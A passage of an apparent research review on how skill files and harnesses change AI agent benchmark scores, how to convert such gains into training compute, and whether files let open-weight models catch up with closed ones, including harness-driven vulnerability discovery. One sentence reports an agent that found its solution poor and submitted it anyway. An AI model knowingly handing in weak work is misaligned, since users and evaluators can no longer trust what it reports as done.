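SkillsBench assumes that suitable skills are already on the agent's machine. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in stages. They collected 34,198 openly licensed skills and ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 84 SkillsBench tasks, three times in each setting.

| Setting | Pass rate | Gain over no skills (pp) |
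|---|---|---|
| Agent must load all the skills written for the task | 55.4% | 20.0 |
| Agent decides which of them to load | 51.2% | 15.8 |
| The same skills, mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| Agent searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 4.7 |
| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| No skills | 35.4% | – |

Most of the loss occurred before the agent had to search for anything. When Claude was given the right skills directly, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and this fell to 31% when distracting skills were included. Searching made this harder, because even the best search method found only about two thirds of the right skills in its first five results. In the hardest setting, Claude opened a skill in 16% of runs.

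Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 opened skills more often in that setting and scored slightly lower than with no skills. Kimi K2.5 scored 19.8% instead of 21.8%, and Qwen3.5 scored 19.7% instead of 20.5%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. That may be right, but the differences amount to about five runs out of 252 for Kimi K2.5 and two for Qwen3.5.

Liu and colleagues argue that SkillsBench overstates the uplift from skills because its skills almost spell out the solution. In one task, the agent had to count flood days at US river stations. One skill explained how to download the water levels, another gave the web address of the flood thresholds, and a third contained code for counting the days. The benchmark's leakage check looks for task-specific details, so general instructions that together cover every step can pass it.

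Whether this is a flaw depends on how people use skills. The river office in the earlier example wrote its file for a job it does every month, so it would normally have a close match. Someone who installs a few popular skills and hopes for a better agent can expect results nearer the bottom of the table. Even those results may understate what is possible, because 34,198 skills are a small part of what people have published.

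Liu and colleagues also tested skills on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed with skills in mind. Claude's pass rate rose from 57.7% with no skills to 61.4% with skills it found in the collection, and to 65.5% when it could adapt them first. To adapt them, Claude attempted the task, noted which skills had helped and combined the useful parts into a new skill, without access to the official checker. Claude had no such practice attempt when tested without skills, so part of the last 4-point gain may come from the extra work.

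Adapting skills did not make up for missing content. On SkillsBench, with the task's own skills removed from the collection, Claude scored 38.4% before the remaining skills were adapted and 37.9% after.

### Measuring one file at a time

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests whether a particular skill works by generating tasks from the skill itself. The researchers work at Tessl, which runs a skill registry. They applied the system to about 500 published skills, which gave some 1,000 tasks, and tested 19 combinations of model and harness. A language model gave every solution two scores, one for achieving the goal and one for following the skill's instructions.

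Overall scores rose by 5.5 to 22.1 points, mostly because agents followed the instructions better. Claude Opus 4.8's score for following instructions rose from 59.8 to 88.0, while its score for achieving the goal rose only from 93.3 to 97.5. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their test design makes a gain likely. For instance, one skill teaches a renamed command, and the scoring gives points for using the new name. This helps a company that wants work done its own way, but doing the same job in a different style does not make an agent more capable.

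*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) uses a stricter test for software skills. For each skill, it compares results on ten requirements with and without the skill, then calculates the probability of a difference that large if the skill had no effect. If the probability is below 5%, it classes the skill as "Golden" if results improved or "Harmful" if they worsened. Otherwise, it classes the skill as "Ineffective".

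Ten requirements are very few for such a test. If the skill has no effect, each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the probability that k changes all go the same way is 2/2ᵏ, which is 6.25% for five changes and 3.1% for six. A skill that turned five failures into successes and broke nothing would therefore count as ineffective. The benchmark defines "ineffective" to mean only that the test detected no effect, and anyone screening a registry for harmful skills would need to remember this.

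Even when a skill file scores well, the runs have tested only part of it. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) split skills into rules of the form "when this condition holds, the agent shall do that". A run covers a rule if the condition comes up, whether or not the agent obeys. If the water level in a July record never jumps, for example, the river office learns nothing about whether its rule for moved gauges works. They found 4,283 rules in the SkillsBench skills. Across five combinations of model and harness, average coverage ranged from only 38.7% to 45.5%. A language model judged which rules each run covered, and it agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 359 sampled cases.

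The same method shows where agents ignored their instructions. Tan and colleagues rewrote skills to emphasise the neglected rules, without adding new information, and reran the failed tasks. On average, 16.0% of the new attempts succeeded, ranging from 7.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash to 30.7% with GPT-5.5. Some of those tasks would probably have passed on a second try with the original skill, because Tan and colleagues had picked them after a single failure. Still, the result suggests that some files contain more useful guidance than agents use.

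### Other explanations for the gain

Adding a skill also makes the context longer, and SkillsBench does not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao et al., 2026) reports this control for four models. On ordinary programming and data tasks, skills found by keyword search did no better than irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 87% of the tasks with nothing added, 84% with irrelevant skills and 83% with the retrieved skills.

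They then created tasks that depended on invented conventions, such as a made-up checksum, which only one skill explained. The models solved none of these tasks without that skill and 72% to 100% with it. A large gain was expected because the tasks were impossible without the skill, but the irrelevant text did not help at all. The experiment is only indirect evidence about agents, because the models answered in a single step without tools, but it does make length an unlikely explanation for the SkillsBench gains.

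Skills may also help by making the agent work longer. Zhang points out that this matters when deciding how best to spend a fixed budget, but not when deciding whether to install a skill, because the extra work is part of what the skill does. Zhang cites a study of web agents in which the gain from added guidance could disappear once the agent without guidance got more steps. However, on the 40 SkillsBench tasks that Xu and Wu ran, GPT-5.4 Mini's success rate rose from 26.7% without skills to 42.5% with the original skills, while its token use stayed almost the same, at about 47,500 per task. Replacing it with the larger GPT-5.5 added a further 21.7 points, more than the skills had added.

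The way Li and colleagues chose the tasks is a more serious problem. Their guidelines required tasks to be much easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. The 16.6 points are therefore an average over tasks chosen partly because skills helped. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 for quality, against 6.2 for published skills in general.

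The benchmark also covers only work that an agent can do from a command line in a container. Agents that click through graphical programs, work in teams or pursue a project for weeks may benefit either more or less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, and it's hard to say whether the gain would be larger or smaller with those. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points, less than the 11.1 points the older Opus 4.7 gained, but GPT-5.5 started from a higher pass rate than either and gained 15.8.

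### What a regulator can read from the number

Zhang suggests borrowing a rule from clinical trials, where researchers must define the effect they are estimating by stating the population, the treatment, the outcome, how they handle events such as a patient stopping the drug, and how they summarise the result. For SkillsBench, the population is a set of command-line tasks chosen because skills could help. The treatment is access to good skills, and the outcome is a pass from an automatic checker. If an agent ignores the skills, the run still counts. The summary is the difference between average pass rates with and without skills. Changing any of these may change the measured uplift, as happened when Liu and colleagues made the agent search for its skills.

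A regulator can safely conclude that a model's score without skills is not its limit, because all 18 combinations improved with no change to the weights, usually by more than 10 points. For misuse, the top row of Liu and colleagues' table is probably the most relevant, because a person with a specific harmful aim and a good file for it can tell the agent to use that file. The small gains of agents that search at random therefore offer little reassurance.

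However, the average does not reliably predict how much a skill file would help with a dangerous task. The effect on individual SkillsBench tasks ranges from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of more than 90, so a model that passes 30% of a hazardous test might gain nothing from a new file or might pass nearly all of it. The benchmark's security tasks include detecting intrusions, which is a poor guide to how much a file would help someone carry out an intrusion. SkillsBench also measures agents working alone, so it does not estimate human uplift.

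To measure the uplift for a particular danger, a regulator would have to run the paired test on that danger, with the best files available and clear instructions to use them. The test would also need to be fairly large. With 40 tasks and three runs of each, the 95% intervals in Xu and Wu's comparisons extended 8 to 13 points either side of the estimate, so a test of that size could easily miss a real gain of 5 points.

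## How much does the rest of the scaffold matter, and can its effect be expressed as training compute?

A skill file is only one part of a scaffold. The harness determines which tools the agent has, how much of its earlier work it can see and when it has to stop. A different harness raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 70.3% to 100% on one benchmark. In another test, two popular commercial harnesses did no better than simple research ones.

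Researchers sometimes express such gains as the extra training compute a developer would have needed for the same improvement. That amount depends on the model and the task, so a scaffold has no single compute value.

### Turning a better score into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is a common unit for comparing improvements made after a model's initial training, and calculating it takes four steps.

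1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the addition.
2. Measure its score p* with the addition.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the addition would score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step needs a scaling curve, which relates training compute to scores. Suppose a developer has trained five models from the same family and tested them on the same tasks with a basic harness. The numbers are invented.

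| Training compute (FLOP) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 10²² | 10% |
| 10²³ | 25% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% |
| 10²⁵ | 75% |
| 10²⁶ | 90% |

With a better harness, the model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP solves 75% of the tasks. Reaching 75% with the basic harness would take a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP, so the better harness has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

For scores between the rows, it helps to use odds, meaning successes divided by failures. In this table, ten times as much compute always triples the odds. If a scaffold multiplies the odds by r, and ten times the compute multiplies them by k, then

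compute-equivalent gain = 10^(log r / log k).

A rise from 50% to 65% is then equivalent to 3.7 times the compute, while an equal rise from 75% to 90% is equivalent to 10 times. The slope of the curve matters even more. The harness that raised the score from 50% to 75% would have a gain of only about 3 if ten times the compute multiplied the odds by 9, but about 500 if it multiplied them by 1.5. The average uplift of 16.6 points in SkillsBench therefore can't be converted into compute until someone measures a curve for those tasks.

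### The published estimates

Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. They usually calculated a lower limit on the compute-equivalent gain by finding a small model with an addition that beat a larger model without it. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. It beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, so its gain there was at least 20. The gain was at least 7 on another set of questions and 1 in translation, where the tools brought no significant improvement.

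Most of the additions in the review had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Several changed only what surrounds the model.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | about 2 on two benchmarks, over 26 on a third | 5 to 50 times |
| Examples of step-by-step reasoning | about 9 on some mathematics problems, over 67 on a letter puzzle | up to 10 times |
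| LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions | over 10 on programming tasks | about 80 times |

The last column matters because the measure counts only training compute. LATS let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, but only by using far more compute on every task.

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. The figure for LATS relies on their estimate that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, and the two models probably differed in other ways. For another benchmark, they drew a curve through only two points and got a gain of about 400. They gave no figure for many of the agents they reviewed, because a bare language model could not do the task at all, which left no starting score from which to calculate a ratio.

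Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) gives a newer estimate. It fits a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's earlier models to their scores, then finds the point on the curve that matches o1, the company's first reasoning model. On a set of hard science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to about 9 times as much training compute. Across other models and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* uses that central value in the debate over compute-based rules.

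Epoch's figure is for reasoning models, which developers create by training a model's weights further, so it is not an estimate for scaffolds. It also combines the effect of that training with the effect of longer thinking, which multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by 10 to 20. But the variation between tasks is similar to what Davidson and colleagues found. Claude's gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on the science questions.

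Gundlach, Brown and colleagues measured the effect of more recent scaffolds in money instead. Their 2026 analysis covers 18 models on a public leaderboard that records both accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, a scaffold built for the benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. They had separately estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. They caution that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks and work less well on other tasks.

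### When only the harness changes

In February 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether commercial coding harnesses beat the simpler ones it normally uses. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest.

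METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

The logs suggest some reasons. Most people who use Claude Code and Codex check in on the work, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Claude made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes to the prompts could have moderately improved the commercial harnesses.

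*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also found that the choice of harness affected token use much more than success. It tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had a typical way of failing that was the same for both models. Agents in OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out, while those in OpenHands often failed at checking their work or ran out of turns.

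The two results are compatible because they measure different things. METR (2026) distinguishes the score an agent reaches at a fixed level of spending from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. With a generous budget, a wasteful harness may eventually solve the same tasks as an efficient one, but the difference between them would be much more noticeable on a small budget.

### Seventy or a hundred per cent on the same games

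The largest recent differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. The score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people, and 100% means completing every level in no more moves than the human baseline.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses used by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

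| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for the last two models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November.

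At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra did better with the adapter and its run cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098 with the standard harness. Keeping the earlier work mattered more on this benchmark than reasoning harder about each move. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to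 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

That change mostly removed a handicap. An outside team then added a method of working. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the moves so far and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games. A little of the gain may come from second attempts, because the team used a higher reasoning effort to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

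### A controlled comparison

When two developers test their models in different scaffolds, you can't tell from the scores which model is better. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured the size of this problem by running five models in the same three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting the data, and used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

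One scaffold was a ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
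| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models this was true at Level 1, but at Level 2 the strongest model, Opus 4.7, had the largest gap between scaffolds. It answered 56% of those questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

The 28-point gap is uncertain because the table leaves out many Claude runs that were broken by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus at Level 2 is 14 points. Counting them as failures penalizes the scaffold for an unrelated fault, but leaving them out could make the scaffold look better than it is, because the fault occurred when agents fetched web pages and may have removed some of the harder questions.

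The ReAct agents also had different tools: a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is a cleaner test of structure. Gemini answered 75.2% of the Level 2 questions correctly with the three roles and 86.0% with the plan, which cost little more than half as much per correct answer. But Haiku did very badly with the same plan at Level 1, scoring 22.6%.

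### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baselines. METR compared commercial harnesses with ones that already worked well, so there may have been little left to fix. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness removed the models' earlier reasoning, which OpenAI's models had learned to rely on because the company trains them with it in view.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, found the same pattern when they asked AI models to improve harnesses automatically. Weak starting harnesses improved far more than strong ones. They also tested unmodified harnesses. On questions about office documents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.1% in a deliberately basic harness of about 130 lines, and between 50.5% and 73.4% in five existing ones. The reported uplift from the best harness could therefore be 39 points or almost none, depending on which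 of the others it was compared with.

The type of task matters too. The best harness for the office questions, mini-SWE-agent, scored 17.2% on GAIA, the lowest of the five, while OpenHands scored 50.8%. Ursekar and colleagues used a different model for GAIA, so the task may not be the whole explanation. But memory plausibly matters more in some tasks than in others. An agent repairing a program can reopen the files to see what it has done, whereas an agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game knows the rules only from its earlier moves.

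When runs have time or token limits, a harness that uses more of either can score lower. Ursekar and colleagues counted runs that timed out as failures, and their five harnesses scored between 33.3% and 60.7% on command-line tasks, a much wider range than Vats and Golev found on similar work. METR allowed its agents at least 8 million tokens, so an agent could waste many of them without scoring lower.

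A scaffold can also make little difference because the model has no room to improve. With plain ReAct, Gemini and GPT-5.5 already correctly answered every Level 2 question that had an attached document, so planning could not help them on those questions. Haiku, by contrast, handled documents badly even with a plan.

Newer models may also do for themselves what a scaffold used to do for them. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models, and reasoning models now reason step by step without being asked. Starace switched reasoning off for all five models to control costs, so the planning scaffolds may have supplied some of the thinking that the models would normally do anyway. The ARC-AGI-3 results also partly fit this explanation. In the standard harness, which handicapped all three models in the same way, scores rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol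 to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Yet those newer models still gained about 30 points or more from the adapter. Although training can make a model less dependent on harnesses in general, it can also make it more dependent on a particular one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two to each other, which outsiders could not easily copy. Claude models did unusually well in Claude Code on one of their benchmarks, though METR's test found no such advantage. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain important, but acknowledge that future models might build the tools they need as they work.

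### One scaffold, many compute values

Nobody knows whether GAIA scores follow the invented scaling curve, but if they do, switching from the worst scaffold to the best would raise Opus 4.7's Level 2 score as much as using about 20 times the training compute. For GPT-5.5 on the same questions, where the score rose from about 76% to 82%, this compute-equivalent gain would be about 2 times. If the broken Claude runs count as failures, the gain for Opus falls from about 20 times to less than 4.

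A gain can also be below 1. Gundlach and colleagues found that replacing a general scaffold with a specialised one on GAIA improved some models but made others worse, as if they had been trained with less compute. Ursekar and colleagues found that harnesses optimised for one model kept only part of their gain when used with another.

The conversion from scores to compute stops being useful near the top of the scale. On the invented curve, going from 98.6% to 99.9% would count as a further 260-fold increase in compute, although the two scores differ by only 13 tasks in a thousand. No finite amount of compute would correspond to a score of 100%, because the curve approaches that level without reaching it. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore easier to understand as two scores, one for each harness, than as an amount of training compute.

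## Can text files let freely available models catch up with restricted ones?

An open-weight model with good skill files can outperform a stronger closed model that has none. When Li and colleagues ran both in the OpenHands harness, GLM 5.1 solved 58.4% of the SkillsBench tasks with skills, while GPT-5.5 solved 51.5% without them. But GPT-5.5 users can add the same files, and with them the model solved 67.3%. Giving skills to both models reduced GPT-5.5's lead from 18.8 percentage points to 8.9.

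Even without skill files, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the leading open-weight model trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. Skill files matter for governance if they let someone match a closed model's abilities before an open-weight model can do so unaided.

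### When both models have the files

The table gives results for some of the models that Li and colleagues ran in OpenHands.

| Model | Weights | Without skills | With skills | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 |
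| GLM 5.1 | open | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 |

GLM 5.1 gained the most, and its result fits a broader pattern. The six models from Chinese developers, who usually publish their weights, gained an average of 21 points in this harness, compared with 12 for the other nine models.

Weaker models have more failures to fix, but that explains only part of the difference. Three of the Chinese models and three of the closed ones started at almost the same level, between 29% and 34%, yet the Chinese models gained 23 points on average and the closed ones 15.

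The harness may have held the closed models back. Li and colleagues also tested three of them in their own developers' harnesses, and all three gained more from skills there. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gained 24.8 points in Gemini CLI and reached 60.8%, above GLM 5.1's score. A fair comparison would run every model in every harness. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), from the University of Oxford, describes a plan to do that for closed and Chinese open-weight models, on research tasks in materials science and biology, but does not yet report results.

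In other experiments, the files widened the gap. *WikiSkill* had models of different sizes develop skill files through repeated attempts at five kinds of task. Within the Qwen family of open-weight models, the average gain from the files rose with size, from 12.3 points for the 4-billion-weight model to 17.5 for the 9-billion model and 23.9 for the 27-billion model. The 9-billion model with its files scored 47.4%, above the 39.4% that the 27-billion model scored without any. But when both had files, the larger model's lead grew from 9.5 points to 15.9.

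Each model had developed its own files, so the larger one may have written better ones. But larger models also gained more when all three used the same spreadsheet skill, which the 27-billion-parameter model had developed. The skill added 18 points to the smallest model's score, 26 to the middle one's and 41 to the score of the model that developed it.

WikiSkill also allows a comparison between open and closed models. On the four benchmarks where Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash developed files, its average lead over the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model fell only slightly, from 4.3 points to 3.9. Its lead over Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B grew from about 1 point to 11.

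A skill file seems to help most when a model can carry out a procedure well but would not have come up with it. GLM 5.1 probably fits that description on many SkillsBench tasks. A much weaker model may fail to carry out the procedure even after reading it. This probably happened with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the lowest starting score on SkillsBench and gained only 4.1 points. A much stronger model may not need the file. Whether files narrow the gap between two models would then depend on how capable each one is, so there is no reason to expect one answer for open and closed models in general.

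### Files that one model writes for another

A person with access to a strong model could have it write instruction files for a weaker one, which would transfer some of the strong model's know-how without any training. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, tried this in January 2026 with mixed results. Later studies also appear to disagree.

*WikiSkill* reports the most encouraging result for open-weight models. It tested four of them on four benchmarks, using instruction files that Gemini 3.5 Flash had developed. Scores rose in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though in one by only a tenth of a point. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rose from 36.1% to 61.2% with Gemini's files, compared with 59.7% with its own files and 63.7% for Gemini itself.

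Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-DISCO*, had the older GPT-4o produce code instead of prose. Their system collects an agent's successful runs, rewrites them as small programs and groups the parts that have the same structure. One run might look for a book in two drawers and on a desk, and another for a mug on two shelves and in a drawer. Both follow the same loop:

1. Go to the next place.
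2. Open it if it opens.
3. Check for the object, and repeat until it turns up.
4. Take the object.

The system turns each such pattern into a Python function, tests it on new tasks and keeps it only if it works. Five functions were enough for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With them, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 54.5% to 98.5%, slightly above the 96.3% that GPT-4o scored without them. GPT-4o scored 99.3% with the functions, so the gap between the two models shrank from 42 points to less than 1.

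On WebArena, which tests agents on realistic websites, the same method raised Qwen3.5-9B's score only from 21.2% to 23.9%. GPT-4o gained more, so its lead over Qwen3.5-9B grew from 2.7 points to 5.2. Guo and colleagues say their method suits tasks with a repeatable procedure and doesn't help with tasks such as writing or reading comprehension.

Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) concluded in *SkillMentor* that the transfer of skills from strong to weak models is limited. They trained a small model as a "mentor" for other agents. The mentor invents tasks, looks for those where the agent does much worse than a strong reference model, and writes a skill to fix the problem. It keeps the skill only if the agent then does clearly better. Skills the mentor wrote for Qwen3.5-9B raised the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's score on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, from 24.4% to 31.3%. Skills written for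 Qwen3.5-4B itself raised its score to 35.1%.

They attribute this to a stronger agent making fewer mistakes, so its collection of skills omits steps that a weaker agent needs. The mentor wrote 29 skills for the 9-billion model and 42 for the 4-billion one. Skills also transferred well from weaker models to stronger ones, and those made for a model with only 0.6 billion weights helped the 9-billion model as much as its own did. In WikiSkill, however, a spreadsheet skill from the smallest Qwen model cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skill contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which kept Gemini from using complete scripts.

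*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results for unmodified files. It tested weaker models with public skill files that already helped a strong model, including Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill. In six of eight cases, the weaker model did worse with the file than without it. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 improved from 59.0% to 67.5% with the file, while GPT-5.4 mini fell from 48.0% to 39.5%.

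Lan and colleagues suspected that the strong model was filling in steps that the file left out, such as reopening a workbook to check the result. They had a language model break each run into steps and label each step by its role, for instance preparation, action or check. The difference between a strong run of m steps and a weak run of n steps is then

d = (cost of mismatched steps + number of unmatched steps) / (m + n).

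Suppose a strong agent cleaning the river office's data reads the file, runs the script, counts the rows and saves the result. If a weaker agent does the same but skips the count, one of the seven steps across the two runs is unmatched, so d = 1/(4 + 3) ≈ 0.14. Lan and colleagues' system finds differences that recur across tasks, edits the skill to spell out the missing steps, and has the weak agent try again. It keeps the version that does best on separate tasks.

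The adapted files gave the highest pass rate in all eight cases, once in a tie with another method. The median improvement over using no file was only 5 percentage points, but GPT-4.1 mini's pass rate on spreadsheets rose from 15.5% to 48.5%.

Following the same steps as a strong model was not enough. With the original spreadsheet skill, GPT-5.4 mini's runs became much more like those of GPT-5.4, with d falling from 0.227 to 0.111, yet it solved fewer tasks, presumably because it did some of the right steps badly. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can restore steps a model leaves out but can do little when the model lacks the ability a task requires.

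| Study and task | Weaker model | No file | File made for a stronger model | File made or adapted for the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, household game | Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 98.5% | – |
| Guo and colleagues, websites | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.2% | 23.9% | – |
| *WikiSkill*, spreadsheets | Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3% | 50.5% | 33.6% |
| Bao and colleagues, simulated apps | Qwen3.5-4B | 24.4% | 31.3% | 35.1% |
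| Bao and colleagues, simulated apps | Qwen3.5-2B | 23.1% | 24.3% | 32.0% |
| Lan and colleagues, spreadsheets | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| Lan and colleagues, data analysis | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Bao and colleagues use "limited" to mean that a borrowed collection of skills helped the weaker model less than its own collection did. Every borrowed collection they tested was still better than none. The real conflict is with Lan and colleagues, who found that unmodified files often did harm.

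One likely reason is that the files in the other three studies came from practice on the same kind of task as the test. Lan and colleagues started from general public skills, which may include a lot that the task doesn't need. WikiSkill also put its files straight into the prompt, whereas Lan and colleagues' agents had to choose and open a skill themselves.

The form of the file also matters. In the household game, Guo and colleagues' functions carry out most of the steps, so even a small model has few chances to make a mistake. With a written procedure, the model has to carry out every step itself.

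A strong model can therefore help a weaker one a great deal, but its own files are not always the best ones to pass on. Someone who wants to improve a particular open-weight model would do better to test and revise the files on that model, and to use scripts where possible. This takes modest resources. Lan and colleagues used 20 practice tasks and 30 validation tasks per benchmark.

A file adapted for a weaker model may also help a stronger one. The spreadsheet skill adapted for GPT-5.4 mini raised GPT-5.4's score to 81.3%. GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.4 mini by 11 points with no file and by 30 with this one.

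### Did small models match Mythos?

The question has been most contentious in software security, where Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models. The security company AISLE claimed that small models could also find the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. Critics replied that AISLE had shown the small models the relevant code and given them hints. AISLE sells its own security system, so it has a commercial interest in the view that the system around a model matters more than access to the best model.

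The criticism matters because finding a vulnerability involves deciding where in a large program to look, recognising the flaw, and confirming that it is real. Showing a model the right piece of code does the first of these tasks for it. This is also a poor test of how often the model raises false alarms, because a model that reports a flaw in everything will be right whenever there is one.

Models differ a lot in how many vulnerabilities they find, even when they are given the right code. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) gave four models 21 files that each contained a known vulnerability, but did not describe the vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 found 14 of them and the small open-weight Gemma-4-31B found 4. Adding information about how each program fits together raised these numbers to 15 and 5. The vulnerabilities were already public, so the models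 may have seen some of them in training.

However, a scaffold can do much of the searching. In their main experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde used an open-source security harness on a real program whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time. The harness used simple pattern matching to narrow the search to about 150 files that looked risky, and nobody had to point the model at the right one. The model investigated these files and rechecked its own findings, and further review removed duplicates and false reports.

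With this harness, the open-weight GLM-5.3 found 121 confirmed security flaws per run, more than any of the other 23 setups in the study. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found 105.5 and Claude Opus 5 found 76.5. Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion weights, found 96, about as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

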